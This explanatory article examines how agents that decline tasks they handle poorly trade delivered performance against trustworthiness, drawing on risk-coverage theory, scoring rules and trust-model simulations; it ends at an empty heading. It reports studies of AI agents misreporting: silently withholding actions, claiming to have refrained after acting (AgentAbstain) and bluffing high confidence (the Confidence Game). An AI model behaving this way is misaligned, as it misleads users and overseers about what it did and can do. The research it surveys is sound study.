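# Trade-offs between delivered performance and trustworthiness when agents avoid tasks they handle poorly

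## What declining hard tasks does to the two scores

Agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, are seldom equally good at every task, and many decline some requests. When an agent declines the tasks it handles poorly, the average quality of its work rises, but people can rely on it for fewer tasks. Its scores for quality and trustworthiness may therefore move in opposite directions. Whether they do depends on how one measures trustworthiness, and the definitions researchers use give different results for the same agent.

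### Terms

Customers ask a tiler for anything from a plain kitchen splashback to a wet room with a sloping floor. These jobs are all the same kind of task, but they differ in *task level*, the grade of difficulty or of required quality. If the tiler's wet rooms tend to leak and he stops taking them, he is *declining* those jobs. Declining here also includes abstaining from a question, quitting a job part-way and not bidding for it.

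Suppose an agent receives forty requests, attempts thirty, and succeeds at twenty-seven. Its *coverage*, the share of requested tasks it attempts, is 75%. Its *delivered performance*, the success rate on the tasks it attempts, is 90%. Its *fulfilled share*, which divides successes by all requests, including the declined ones, is 67.5%. Fulfilled share equals coverage multiplied by delivered performance.

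*Trustworthiness* is how far people can rely on an agent. *Trust* is what a person or another agent believes about that reliability, and the belief may be wrong. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), a conceptual paper, makes the same distinction between a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness, and notes that different people may perceive the same system differently. A review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues also distinguishes trusting behaviour from both. For example, a householder may hire a tiler she doubts because nobody else is free until March.

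Several definitions count a refusal against the agent. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, adopts Gambetta's definition of trust as A's subjective probability that B will perform an action on which A's welfare depends. An agent that declines a task has not performed the action. Tielman and co-authors, who study how an artificial team member might assess its human teammates, define trustworthiness as combining willingness to do a task with the ability to do it. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the trustworthiness of AI agents into five properties. One is reliability, which requires a correct and complete outcome for a legitimate request and counts improper refusal as a failure.

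Trust also attaches to a particular task. Yu describes it as a three-part relation, as in "Alice trusts Bob to do X", so the tiler can be trustworthy for splashbacks but not for wet rooms. This makes it difficult to rate the tiler with a single number.

### An invented example

The figures here are invented. An agent receives 100 requests at each of five task levels and succeeds at the rates in the table.

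| Task level | Success rate | Successes if it attempts everything | Successes if it declines levels 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 40% | 40 | none attempted |
| 4 | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 30% | 30 | none attempted |
| Total | | 335 of 500 attempts (67%) | 265 of 300 attempts (88%) |

The agent raises its delivered performance from 67% to 88% by declining requests at levels 3 and 5, which leaves its coverage at 60%. Its skill is the same in both columns. It would have succeeded on 70 of the 200 requests it declines and failed on the other 130, so declining them cuts its failures from 165 to 35 but also loses those 70 successes.

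The agent can do badly at level 3 and well at level 4 because levels grade the tasks, and an agent's skill need not follow that grading. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) simulates a market where skill does follow it. The five levels are minimum scores on a single scale (10, 5, 0, −5 and −10), so a performance good enough for one level is good enough for every level below it. In that market, success at a demanding level is evidence that the agent can handle the easier ones. When levels differ in what they require, an agent can be weak at any level, and its results at the neighbouring levels don't reveal the weakness.

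Dropping a difficulty level raises an agent's delivered performance whenever its success rate there is lower than its average over the levels it currently attempts. Unless the agent uses the freed time to do other jobs better, dropping a level never raises the fulfilled share, because the agent can only lose successes. The two scores therefore move in opposite directions when the agent drops a level where it does worse than its average but still sometimes succeeds.

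The agent can also keep raising its delivered performance by declining the weakest level it still attempts. Once levels 3 and 5 are gone, the weakest is level 4, at 80%, and declining it raises delivered performance to 92.5%. Declining level 2, at 90%, then leaves only level 1, with 95% delivered performance, 20% coverage, and a fulfilled share of 19%. An agent that optimized only for delivered performance would end up there. How many levels it should decline depends on how harmful a failure is compared with a refusal.

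### Three ways to score trustworthiness

| Measure of trustworthiness | Attempts everything | Declines levels 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled share | 67% | 53% |
| Success at the weakest level | 30% | 0% |
| Success once the agent has accepted | 67% | 88% |

Fulfilled share suits a user who sends all her work to one agent and has to handle whatever it leaves undone. For her, the selective agent is 14 points less trustworthy. The size of the loss depends on her mix of requests. A user who sends only requests at levels 1, 2 and 4 is never refused and gets a fulfilled share of 88% under either policy. A user with 20 requests at level 1, 40 at level 3 and 40 at level 5 would get 47 successes from the agent that attempts everything and 19 from the agent that declines. Qi and colleagues account for this dependence by defining trustworthiness as an average over the situations an agent meets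 in deployment, with each of the five properties averaged separately. They warn that scores from a benchmark with a different mix are unreliable estimates of trustworthiness.

Success at the weakest level matters to users who cannot predict the level of the next request and for whom one uncovered case ruins the value of the rest, such as a hospital with a single night interpreter. The selective agent drops to zero on this measure, which is too harsh because the measure treats a refusal and a botched job alike. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time botches seven jobs in ten, and a patient who is refused at once may be better off than one who receives a wrong translation. The measure is also coarse, because an agent scores zero whether it declines one level or four.

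Users who can turn to other providers, and who hear of a refusal early enough to do so, have most reason to care about how often the agent succeeds at tasks it accepts. For them, declining hard tasks makes the agent more trustworthy, because its acceptance becomes a more reliable sign of success. But this success rate is the same as delivered performance, so anyone who uses it to measure trustworthiness will find no trade-off. Much of any disagreement about whether declining makes an agent less trustworthy is about whether to count refused requests in the denominator of the success rate.

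An agent can also attempt any task the user wants and state its chance of success beforehand, so that she can decide which attempts are worth having. *Calibration* is how closely those stated chances match how often the agent succeeds. If it states a 40% chance at level 3 and succeeds 40 times in 100, it is well calibrated at that level, even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

### A comparison that misleads

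A generalist agent that declines nothing and succeeds 75% of the time at every level completes 375 of the 500 requests, 110 more than the selective agent. But it ranks well below the selective agent on delivered performance, at 75% against 88%.

Comparing the two averages is a mistake because they cover different sets of tasks, but the ranking does carry some information. On levels 1, 2 and 4, the selective agent is better, with 265 successes to the generalist's 225. A customer who could sort her requests by level would send those three to the selective agent and levels 3 and 5 to the generalist. She would get 415 successes, more than from either agent alone.

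An observer who takes 88% for the selective agent's general rate makes a worse mistake. That rate implies about 177 successes in the 200 requests at levels 3 and 5. The agent would succeed on 70 if made to try them all, and it succeeds on none while it declines them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a mean pass rate does not reveal how the chance of success varies across tasks, and that even knowing the exact chance of success on each tested task leaves uncertainty about untested ones. Selective declining makes this problem worse than ordinary sampling does, because the tasks that go unobserved are the ones where the agent is weak. The observer therefore predictably overestimates the agent's general success rate.

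People may be less naive than this observer. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose AI agent and found that their trust varied by task. Mean trust was 3.95 for a recommendation task and 3.10 for drafting an email, while the wish to approve the agent's action beforehand rose from 2.50 to 4.65. However, the paper links the difference to whether the students could still reject the result, and they were rating tasks they had given to the agent. The ratings therefore don't show what they would assume about a task the agent had always avoided.

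Real marketplaces use averages of this kind. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters pay workers for small online jobs. *Out the Window* (2019), which describes how a research team collected a video dataset through the site, reports that many of the better-paid jobs are open only to workers with a high enough percentage of approved work, often 95, 98 or 99%. That percentage is a *reputation*, a trust score computed from an agent's past results, and it doesn't account for the length, pay or difficulty of the jobs. A worker who falls below the threshold has to do a number of low-paying tasks to get back above it. Spending fifteen or twenty minutes on a $5 job is therefore riskier than doing a series of short, worse-paid ones, and declining the long job doesn't lower the score.

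The team collected about 50 videos in its first week and hundreds a week once reviewers on workers' forums had confirmed that it acted in good faith. Fear of an unfair rejection had apparently kept away workers who could do the job. Such fear clearly gives workers a reason to avoid tasks, though this account is one requester's impression rather than a measurement of what workers skipped.

A score can also err in the opposite direction, by rewarding agents for attempting tasks they handle poorly. *A Hybrid Simulation Model for Open Software Development Processes* (2021) describes a reliability factor for crowdsourcing workers based on how many submissions they make, regardless of quality. The agent in the invented example would score highest on such a measure by attempting all 500 requests, because its 165 failures would not count against it.

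### Where the framing comes from

No paper appears to state this trade-off outright and report both delivered performance and trustworthiness for the same agents across task levels. The framing combines two largely separate lines of work.

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that lets a model decline inputs on which it has low confidence. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) summarise its main trade-off as higher accuracy at lower coverage. They caution that researchers worked out this trade-off for single-step classification and text generation, and that it does not carry over directly to agents that act in many steps, where doubt accumulates and some actions are irreversible. Concluding that lower coverage means lower trustworthiness is an inference, and it requires a definition of trustworthiness that counts refusals, such as Tielman's.

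The other line of work designs trust models for multi-agent systems, in which programs request services from one another. Lygizou and Kalles come closest to this topic. In their model, Create Assemblies, each request names one of the five quality levels, and the provider judges its own ability and decides whether to accept. They argue that unreliable providers will opt out of tasks beyond them, which raises a requester's probability of getting service from a highly trustworthy provider. This probability is in effect success once accepted. Yet their list of attacks on trust systems includes providers that favour easier tasks because these take less effort, which they class as a form of selective misbehaviour.

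The two passages are consistent because one treats declining as welcome when the provider cannot do the task, and the other treats it as conduct to deter when the provider can. In the invented example, declining level 3, where the agent succeeds 40% of the time, fits the first case. Declining level 4, where it succeeds 80% of the time, to raise an 88% average to 92.5% is much closer to the second. A requester sees only that the provider did not take the job, so she cannot tell the two cases apart without independent knowledge of the provider's ability.

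### Open declining and silent avoidance

The example so far assumes that the user knows about the refusals. In *open declining*, the agent tells her which requests, or which levels, it will not do. In *silent avoidance*, it hands over 300 pieces of work and does not mention the other 200 requests. Coverage, delivered performance and fulfilled share are identical in the two cases, but open declining lets her arrange a *hand-off* of the declined tasks to a person or another agent. Whoever takes them needs to succeed on only 35% of them to bring the total back to the 335 successes that the agent would have reached by attempting everything. Under silent avoidance, she has 265 good results and may believe that the agent has completed all 500 requests. Success once accepted is therefore a defensible measure of trustworthiness only when the agent declines openly.

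Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe a demanding form of openness called informed abstention. The agent stops before its next action and names the missing input, confirmation of the current state or authorisation. It then asks the user, runs one limited check or hands the matter over, and leaves a record that others can audit. They want the record because an agent that continues despite doubt usually does so silently, so nobody can examine the decision afterwards. The same reasoning applies to an agent that silently skips tasks. However, only unmet preconditions trigger informed abstention, so an agent that has every input it needs for a level 3 task but is bad at level 3 would not abstain.

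An agent can tell users every time it refuses a task and still have a public record that omits those refusals, as a Mechanical Turk approval rate does. Anyone who reads 88% in such a record is as badly informed as the user of an agent that refuses silently. Publishing coverage next to delivered performance would fix most of this problem, and publishing both for each level would fix the rest.

Software agents sometimes hold back without telling the user. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models with tools such as email and file access 263 tasks that a sensible agent should not carry out as given, for example because the instructions conflicted or a necessary tool was missing. They checked the log of tool calls for the critical action, where the task had one, and had another language model judge whether the final message amounted to a refusal or a request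 for clarification. The agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8% they withheld the action without telling the user, and in the remaining 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have refrained. Because these tasks were flawed rather than merely hard, the 17.8% is evidence that agents often stop silently, but not an estimate of how often they avoid tasks they handle poorly.

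The effect of that silence on an agent's rank depends on the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure. Their main score is the share of task pairs in which an agent both acts on the sound version of the task and openly abstains on the faulty one. When they gave silent runs half credit, the ranking of the 17 models hardly changed (rank correlation with the original was 0.96). Full credit changed it more (0.81). Kimi K2.5, which was silent in 37.6% of its runs on the faulty tasks, rose from 33.5% to 57.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7, silent in only 6.9%, fell from second place to fifth. Liu and colleagues keep the strict rule because, they argue, a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on.

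## Theory: when declining pays and when an agent admits weakness

An agent that knows its chance of success can work out whether a task is worth attempting. Suppose that a success is worth g to the user, that a failure costs her L, and that a refusal leaves her no better or worse off. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth pg − (1 − p)L to her on average, which is positive only when

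p > L / (g + L).

The agent should attempt tasks above this threshold and decline those below it. When a failure does as much harm as a success does good (g = L = 1), the threshold is 50%. In the five-level example, the agent that attempts everything has 335 successes and 165 failures, for a net value of 170. Levels 3 and 5 contribute −20 and −40, so declining both raises the net value to 230.

The threshold rises with the harm a failure does. If a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 33%, and level 3 (40% success) becomes worth attempting while level 5 (30%) does not. If it does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 90%, so the agent should decline level 4 as well and only breaks even by attempting level 2.

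A refusal can also harm the user, for example if it comes too late for her to find someone else. If this harm is d, the threshold falls to (L − d)/(g + L). With g = L = 1, the agent should decline level 5 only if d is below 0.4, and level 3 only if d is below 0.2. The rule assumes that the agent knows p, that the payoffs are the same for every task, and that work either succeeds fully or fails fully.

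### Why the two scores move apart

Let C be an agent's coverage, F its fulfilled share and P = F/C its delivered performance. The agent drops one level, which makes up a share w of all requests and where it succeeds with probability p. Coverage falls to C − w and the fulfilled share to F − wp. Delivered performance becomes (F − wp)/(C − w), and subtracting the old value P leaves

change in delivered performance = w(P − p) / (C − w).

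This is positive exactly when p is below P. The fulfilled share falls by wp, which is zero only if the agent always fails at that level. For example, dropping level 5 first raises delivered performance by 0.2 × (0.67 − 0.30)/0.8, or 9.25 points, and lowers the fulfilled share by 6 points.

Delivered performance and net value have different cut-offs. Dropping a level raises delivered performance if p is below the agent's average, but it raises net value to the user only if p is below L/(g + L). Once levels 3 and 5 are dropped, the p for level 4 lies between these cut-offs. Dropping level 4 as well raises delivered performance, but net value falls from 230 to 170, which is no better than if the agent had attempted everything.

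One formula combines the two scores:

net value per request = (g + L) × C × (P − threshold).

For the selective agent this is 2 × 0.60 × (0.883 − 0.5) = 0.46, or 230 over 500 requests. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity, on a scale where g + L = 1, to score language models that may leave questions unanswered. An agent that always declines scores zero, and an agent scores above zero only if its delivered performance exceeds the threshold. Users can settle the trade-off with this formula only if they can say how bad a failure is.

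The proof assumes that the success rates at the remaining levels stay fixed and that nobody else does the declined work. Hand-offs change the result. If the person or agent who takes over succeeds with probability q, dropping the level changes the total share of requests fulfilled by w(q − p), which is a gain whenever q is higher than p. The hand-off has its own cost, as *Learning with Rejection* notes with the example of an automated telephone system that routes a caller to a customer representative. If that cost is h, the agent should keep a task only when

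p > q − h / (g + L).

Suppose g = L = 1. If a colleague succeeds 85% of the time and costs 0.3 per task, the agent should keep a task only if its own chance of success is at least 70%. It succeeds at 80% of level 4 tasks, so it keeps them. If the colleague instead succeeds 95% of the time and costs 0.1 per task, the threshold rises to 90%, and the agent should hand level 4 tasks over.

### The risk-coverage curve

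Statisticians came to this problem through machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimal rejection rule and describes how the error and rejection rates are related. In the usual version of Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error and smaller for a rejection. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. This is the same threshold rule as before, because a right answer gains 0.2 compared with rejecting and a wrong one loses 0.8.

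El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the risk-coverage trade-off its name. *Risk* here is the average loss on the tasks an agent accepts. If all failures count equally, it is one minus delivered performance. To draw the curve, one sorts the tasks by chance of success, lets the agent attempt only the surest group, and records coverage and risk. One then adds the next surest group and records both again, until the agent attempts everything. The five-level example yields these points:

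| Levels attempted | Coverage | Risk | Fulfilled share | Net value (g = L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 19% | 90 |
| 1, 2 | 40% | 7.5% | 37% | 170 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 60% | 11.7% | 53% | 230 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 80% | 23.8% | 61% | 210 |
| All five | 100% | 33.0% | 67% | 170 |

Risk rises slowly while the agent adds levels it handles well, then steeply once it reaches level 3. The agent's skill determines the best curve it can achieve, and the user's payoffs determine where on that curve it should stop.

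An agent can also do worse than its best curve if it misjudges which tasks it handles well. If it assumed that its skill followed the level numbers, it would add level 3 before level 4. At 60% coverage, its risk would then be 25% instead of 11.7%, and its net value 150 instead of 230. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) accordingly says only that rejecting more cases can lower risk, and it mentions the area under the curve as a standard way to compare models. That area summarises an agent's performance at every coverage, including many at which no user would want it to work.

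Instead of stating costs, a user might set a maximum failure rate and ask for as much coverage as possible, or set a minimum coverage and ask for as few failures as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both requests and Chow's cost-based version have the same kind of optimal strategy. The agent attempts tasks whose expected loss is below a cut-off, declines those above it, and may need to decide at random whether to attempt those exactly at it.

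A cap on average failures doesn't protect a user from individual attempts that are bad bets. Suppose the user in the example allows a risk of 20%. Failures on levels 1, 2 and 4 are well below that, so the agent can attempt a random 62.5% of the level 3 requests, which brings it to 72.5% coverage with exactly 20% failures. It usually fails at level 3 tasks, but its good results elsewhere keep the average within the limit. If g = L = 1, the user gets 12.5 points less net value than if the agent declined level 3 altogether.

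An agent cannot always reach the end of the curve where it never fails. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this end of the curve for problems where a perfect rule exists and the agent must learn it from examples. With finitely many candidate rules, the agent can avoid failure by answering only where all the rules that fit its examples agree, and the share of cases it must decline shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, such as all straight-line boundaries between two classes, some distributions of cases force it to decline everything. In the five-level example, no perfect rule exists because the agent fails 5% of the time even at level 1, so it can avoid all failures only by refusing all work.

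### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the agent estimates its success rate on level 3 tasks at 60%, but the true rate is 40%. With g = L = 1, it expects to gain 0.2 per task, so it attempts them, but it loses 0.2 per task on average. Over 100 such requests, this reduces the net value from 230 to 210.

An agent's mistaken belief about its success rate does harm only when the believed and true rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss per task is then (g + L) times the distance between the threshold and the true rate, however far off the belief was. An agent that believes it succeeds at 49% of level 5 tasks overestimates its success rate by 19 points, but it still declines them and loses nothing. Underconfidence can do more harm, because an agent that thinks it succeeds at only 45% of level 4 tasks turns down tasks worth 0.6 each.

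An agent that overestimates every level by the same amount still ranks its tasks correctly, so a higher threshold corrects this. But if it believes it succeeds 85% of the time at level 3 and 80% at level 4, no single threshold lets it accept level 4 and decline level 3. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. By analogy, this agent could require 90% confidence at level 3 and 50% elsewhere. Someone would first have to measure its success at level 3 by letting it attempt some of those tasks.

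### Tests that reward guessing

A test can remove an agent's reason to decline even if the agent judges its chances perfectly. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so L is zero and the threshold L/(g + L) is zero too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, some guess has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it reviews grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer containing false statements.

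This kind of score is equivalent to the share of tasks the agent fulfills, so training an agent to do well on the test also trains it not to decline tasks.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. In the example, a 3-point penalty gives the agent that attempts everything a score of −160 and the one that declines levels 3 and 5 a score of 160. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties.

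The paper also recommends stating the threshold in the instructions. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that errors do in practice, but that harm differs between users and applications. If the test doesn't state the penalty, it favours more cautious models as the penalty gets harsher. If the test does state it, a single model can adjust and do best at every threshold. The argument assumes that the test-taker tries to maximise its expected score and can judge its own chances of being right. Terven and colleagues add that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows how likely it is to be right.

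### Agents that gain from being chosen

So far, the agent has had no interests apart from the user's. A contractor who charges by the job, or a company that charges per use of its software, also gains from getting the work, and loses some of that work by admitting weakness.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that reports its chance of success. The agent is rewarded for accuracy under a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that an agent with no other interest does best by reporting its true probability. It also gains if the report persuades a principal, who decides whether it may act, to approve the task. The principal wants to approve only agents above a break-even probability, which is the threshold L/(g + L) in different notation. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever an approval rule can sort the agents perfectly, the principal's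 best rule also gives some agents a reason to misreport their chances.

The principal can allow for this exaggeration because it is predictable. Under the Brier score, an agent expects to lose the square of the difference between its stated and true probabilities. Suppose the break-even probability is 50% and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale. If the principal approves every report of 50% or more, an agent with a 40% chance overstates it by 10 points, losing 0.01 in accuracy and gaining 0.04 from approval. If she requires 70%, that agent would have to overstate its chance by 30 points and lose 0.09, so it reports 40% and she turns it down. An agent with a 60% chance still gains by overstating it by 10 points. Only agents with a chance of 50% or better can claim 70% without a net loss, so the higher threshold leads the principal to approve only the agents she wants to,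 even though some of their reports are false.

This works only if she knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, and if approval is not so valuable that an agent at break-even would profit even from claiming certainty. The model also scores every report against an outcome, whether or not she approved the task. In practice, usually nobody finds out how an agent would have done on a task it never got.

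### The Confidence Game

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can either do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to do it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. The user cannot pay for accuracy, and she sees the agent's result only if she delegates. If success is worth 10 to her, her own effort costs 4 and the fee is 2, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success exceeds 80%.

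The agent sees whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. An agent that reports low confidence is in effect admitting weakness, and it usually loses the job. Agents differ in honesty and in ability, meaning how often they find a task easy. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user knows neither trait and updates her beliefs about both from the reports and from any results she sees.

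In the last round, a strategic agent has no future work to protect, so her decision depends on what Arghal and colleagues call the trust index, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task rather than from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. With the numbers above, these odds must be at least five to one. If agents find half of all tasks easy on average, she must believe at least 80% of agents are honest. If they find 70% easy, about 53% is enough.

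The region of *conditional trust* lies above that level. There, the user delegates when she gets a high report, so every strategic agent reports high on every task. Part of this region also allows *blind trust*, in which she delegates whatever the report. Blind trust requires a very strong reputation for ability and some doubt about honesty. Strategic agents may then send low reports about easy tasks, so a low report can be about a task the agent will probably do well. If the user were certain the agent was honest, she would never delegate on a low report, because it would always mean a hard task. Below the required odds, she distrusts all reports and does the work herself.

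Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round of their two-round game. If every agent reported truthfully and the user knew it, she would take any report of high confidence to mean that the task was easy. Agents fail at 10% of easy tasks, so she would blame a failure on bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee, and fail without losing any of its reputation for honesty, so agents would stop honestly reporting low confidence.

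Once the user expects some bluffing, failures count against an agent, which limits bluffing but doesn't end it. Suppose one failure would lose the agent its next job. Bluffing on a hard task earns today's fee but has a 70% chance of losing the next one. The agent therefore always bluffs if today's fee matters to it more than 70% as much as the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks, and bluffs more often when the user has more faith in its honesty and ability. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.

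Whether an agent is biased towards declining or accepting tasks depends on how it profits. Arghal and colleagues compare their Confidence Game with a game by Camara and Dupuis (2015), in which an expert profits only from reputation. Advising the client not to act keeps the expert's judgement untested, so the expert leans towards that advice. Such an agent has a motive to avoid work that might damage its record, and a reputation based on delivered performance encourages the same behaviour. In the Confidence Game, the fee instead gives agents a motive to accept work. Strategic agents in that game report low confidence on easy tasks only if the user believes that most agents are strategic, and they bluff about hard tasks at the same time.

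Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. They then gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 points when they asked for it outside the game and by 19 points in the game. When it stated a confidence of 90% or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time in the game.

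If agents reported as they did in the first experiment, a user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she were sceptical instead, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports don't contain the information she needs. These figures come from calculations with a simulated user, so they don't show how people would respond.

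The theoretical results depend on several simplifications. The model has two rounds and two possible reports, and the agent knows its chances of success exactly. The user considers only the current task, so she never delegates to learn about the agent. She also cannot withhold the fee after a failure or reward accuracy. Relaxing this last restriction brings the model closer to Lovén and Tarkoma's setting, where false reports persist but the principal can sort agents correctly.

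### A market for lemons in advertised ability

A user often chooses between agents before she has any record of their work. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can decay when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies his argument to networks where software agents hire one another. Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let an agent list its skills and explain how to call them, but the listing has no field for how often the agent succeeds.

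In Mittal's model, providers are either reliable or unreliable, and buyers pay more to those they believe to be reliable. Listings are free and nobody checks them. If one listing attracted more trust than another, every unreliable provider would copy it, so buyers can't learn from a listing whether a provider is reliable, and they treat all providers as average. With equal numbers of providers that succeed 92% and 55% of the time, a buyer expects each one to succeed 73.5% of the time.

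Reliable providers then earn no premium. If reliability takes effort or money, nobody has a reason to provide it, and the success rate across the whole market falls to 55%. The rate falls to the same level if reliable providers leave because they can earn more elsewhere. When there are many grades of quality, each departure lowers the average and may drive out the next-best provider.

Mittal's model has one skill and no refusals, so we can only infer what it implies about declining tasks. An agent that leaves level 3 off its listing gives up the income from that level. It gains no credibility at the other levels, because an agent that is bad at everything can publish the same list. Under Mittal's assumptions, unreliable providers lose nothing by taking tasks beyond their ability, so they have no reason to opt out, although Lygizou and Kalles expect them to.

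Honest advertising becomes possible again if providers can earn a credential that is harder to get without the skill, for example by passing test tasks to which the buyer already knows the answers. The credential must cost a reliable provider no more than the premium it brings, and an unreliable provider more. Mittal's simulation reproduces this switch at the predicted point, but it uses invented success rates and assumes a perfect check on results, so it illustrates the proof and is not independent evidence. The condition fails where nobody can check the work, or where a provider can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name.

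The proof also assumes that providers know which type they are, but Mittal worries most about agents that sincerely overrate themselves. A costly credential doesn't deter such an agent from applying, because it expects to pass as easily as a reliable one. The test can still expose it, but the protection then comes from the test results rather than from the incentive to be honest.

Reputation can supply part of the penalty for overclaiming. By Mittal's rough formula, a provider that values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's stays honest if its chance of getting caught is above about one in nine per period. But to catch it, a buyer has to recognise that a failure came from an overclaim. The Confidence Game shows that this is difficult because an agent that truthfully claims an 80% success rate also fails one job in five. The buyer needs repeated results at the same task level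 to tell an honest agent from an overclaiming one, and an agent that declines a level produces no results there.

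## Simulations of service providers that judge their own ability

In most trust models, customers use past results to choose a provider. In Create Assemblies, a simulated market by Lygizou and Kalles, each provider instead records its own results and uses them to decide whether to take a job. The model is named after assemblies, groups of neurons that form as the connections between them strengthen.

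### How a request finds a provider

A customer broadcasts her request to every provider within range and states the level of service she wants. She always asks first for PERFECT, the top level, which requires a score of 10 on a scale from −10 to 10. If nobody has served her after a fixed wait, she asks for GOOD (at least 5), then OK (at least 0), BAD (at least −5) and finally WORST (at least −10). The model assumes that every customer can manage with poorer service. When a provider refuses, the request therefore passes to other providers or to a lower level.

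Each provider stores a weight w, between 0 and 1, for each combination of customer and level. It accepts a job only if the weight is at least 0.5. The customer then rates the result, and the provider updates the weight:

after a success, w becomes w + α(1 − w);

after a failure, w becomes w − β(1 − w), or zero if that would be negative.

Lygizou and Kalles set both α and β to 0.1. A provider's weight for a new customer starts at 0.5 if the provider has no experience of the customer's level. If it has already worked at that level for other customers, the weight starts at the average of their weights. If the provider fails its first job, the weight drops to 0.45. Every new customer's weight for that level then also starts at 0.45, so the provider declines them all.

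A provider gets a second chance at a higher level if it does a lower-level job for the same customer and its score would have met the higher level's minimum. It then resets its weight for the higher level to 0.5. The reset is reasonable only because all levels are cut-offs on one scale.

### What the weight measures

Lygizou and Kalles describe the weight as the probability of completing the task successfully, but their formulas do not estimate that probability. Each success multiplies the gap between the weight and 1 by 0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 1.1, so the weight of a provider that keeps attempting a level drifts towards 1 if the provider succeeds more than about 47.5% of the time. Providers that succeed 60% and 95% of the time can therefore both end up with weights near 1.

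The weight therefore works as a switch between accepting and declining. Its long-run cut-off is close to 50%, the threshold that suits a user for whom a failure does as much harm as a success does good. A larger β would raise the cut-off for users who suffer more from failures.

The switch also reacts too quickly for new providers and slowly for experienced ones. A new provider with an 80% chance of success has a 20% chance of failing its first job and then declining jobs at that level. After ten straight successes for one customer, the weight is 0.83, and it takes twelve straight failures to bring it below 0.5.

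### The 2025 change

An earlier version of the model performed poorly when providers' abilities changed. In *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2024), each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching to a different performance profile. Customers gained an average of 2.64 points per interaction, compared with 3.15 under FIRE, an older model in which customers choose the provider.

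To find the cause, Lygizou and Kalles traced what happens when a provider that never scores above zero enters the market. Because a failure at one level leaves the weights for the others unchanged, the provider fails at PERFECT, then at GOOD and usually at OK, harming a customer each time. A lucky success prolongs the harm. In their worked case, the provider scores exactly 0 on its first OK job, which counts as a success, and then fails three other customers before its average weight drops just below 0.5.

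Under the new rule, a provider marks itself as bad if its last result was zero or worse. While marked, it sets its weight to 0.45 for any request for PERFECT, GOOD or OK, which makes it decline. A single bad result is now enough to make a provider decline these requests, whereas previously it took three failures for a newcomer or twelve for a veteran.

A marked provider still accepts requests for BAD and WORST, although Lygizou and Kalles would ideally have it serve no one. A result above zero on one of these jobs removes the mark. Its weights at the upper levels then return only to 0.5, and only where its score meets the level's minimum. An experienced provider with a weight of 0.83 can thus lose the benefit of ten successes through one bad day.

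### Declining and recorded trust

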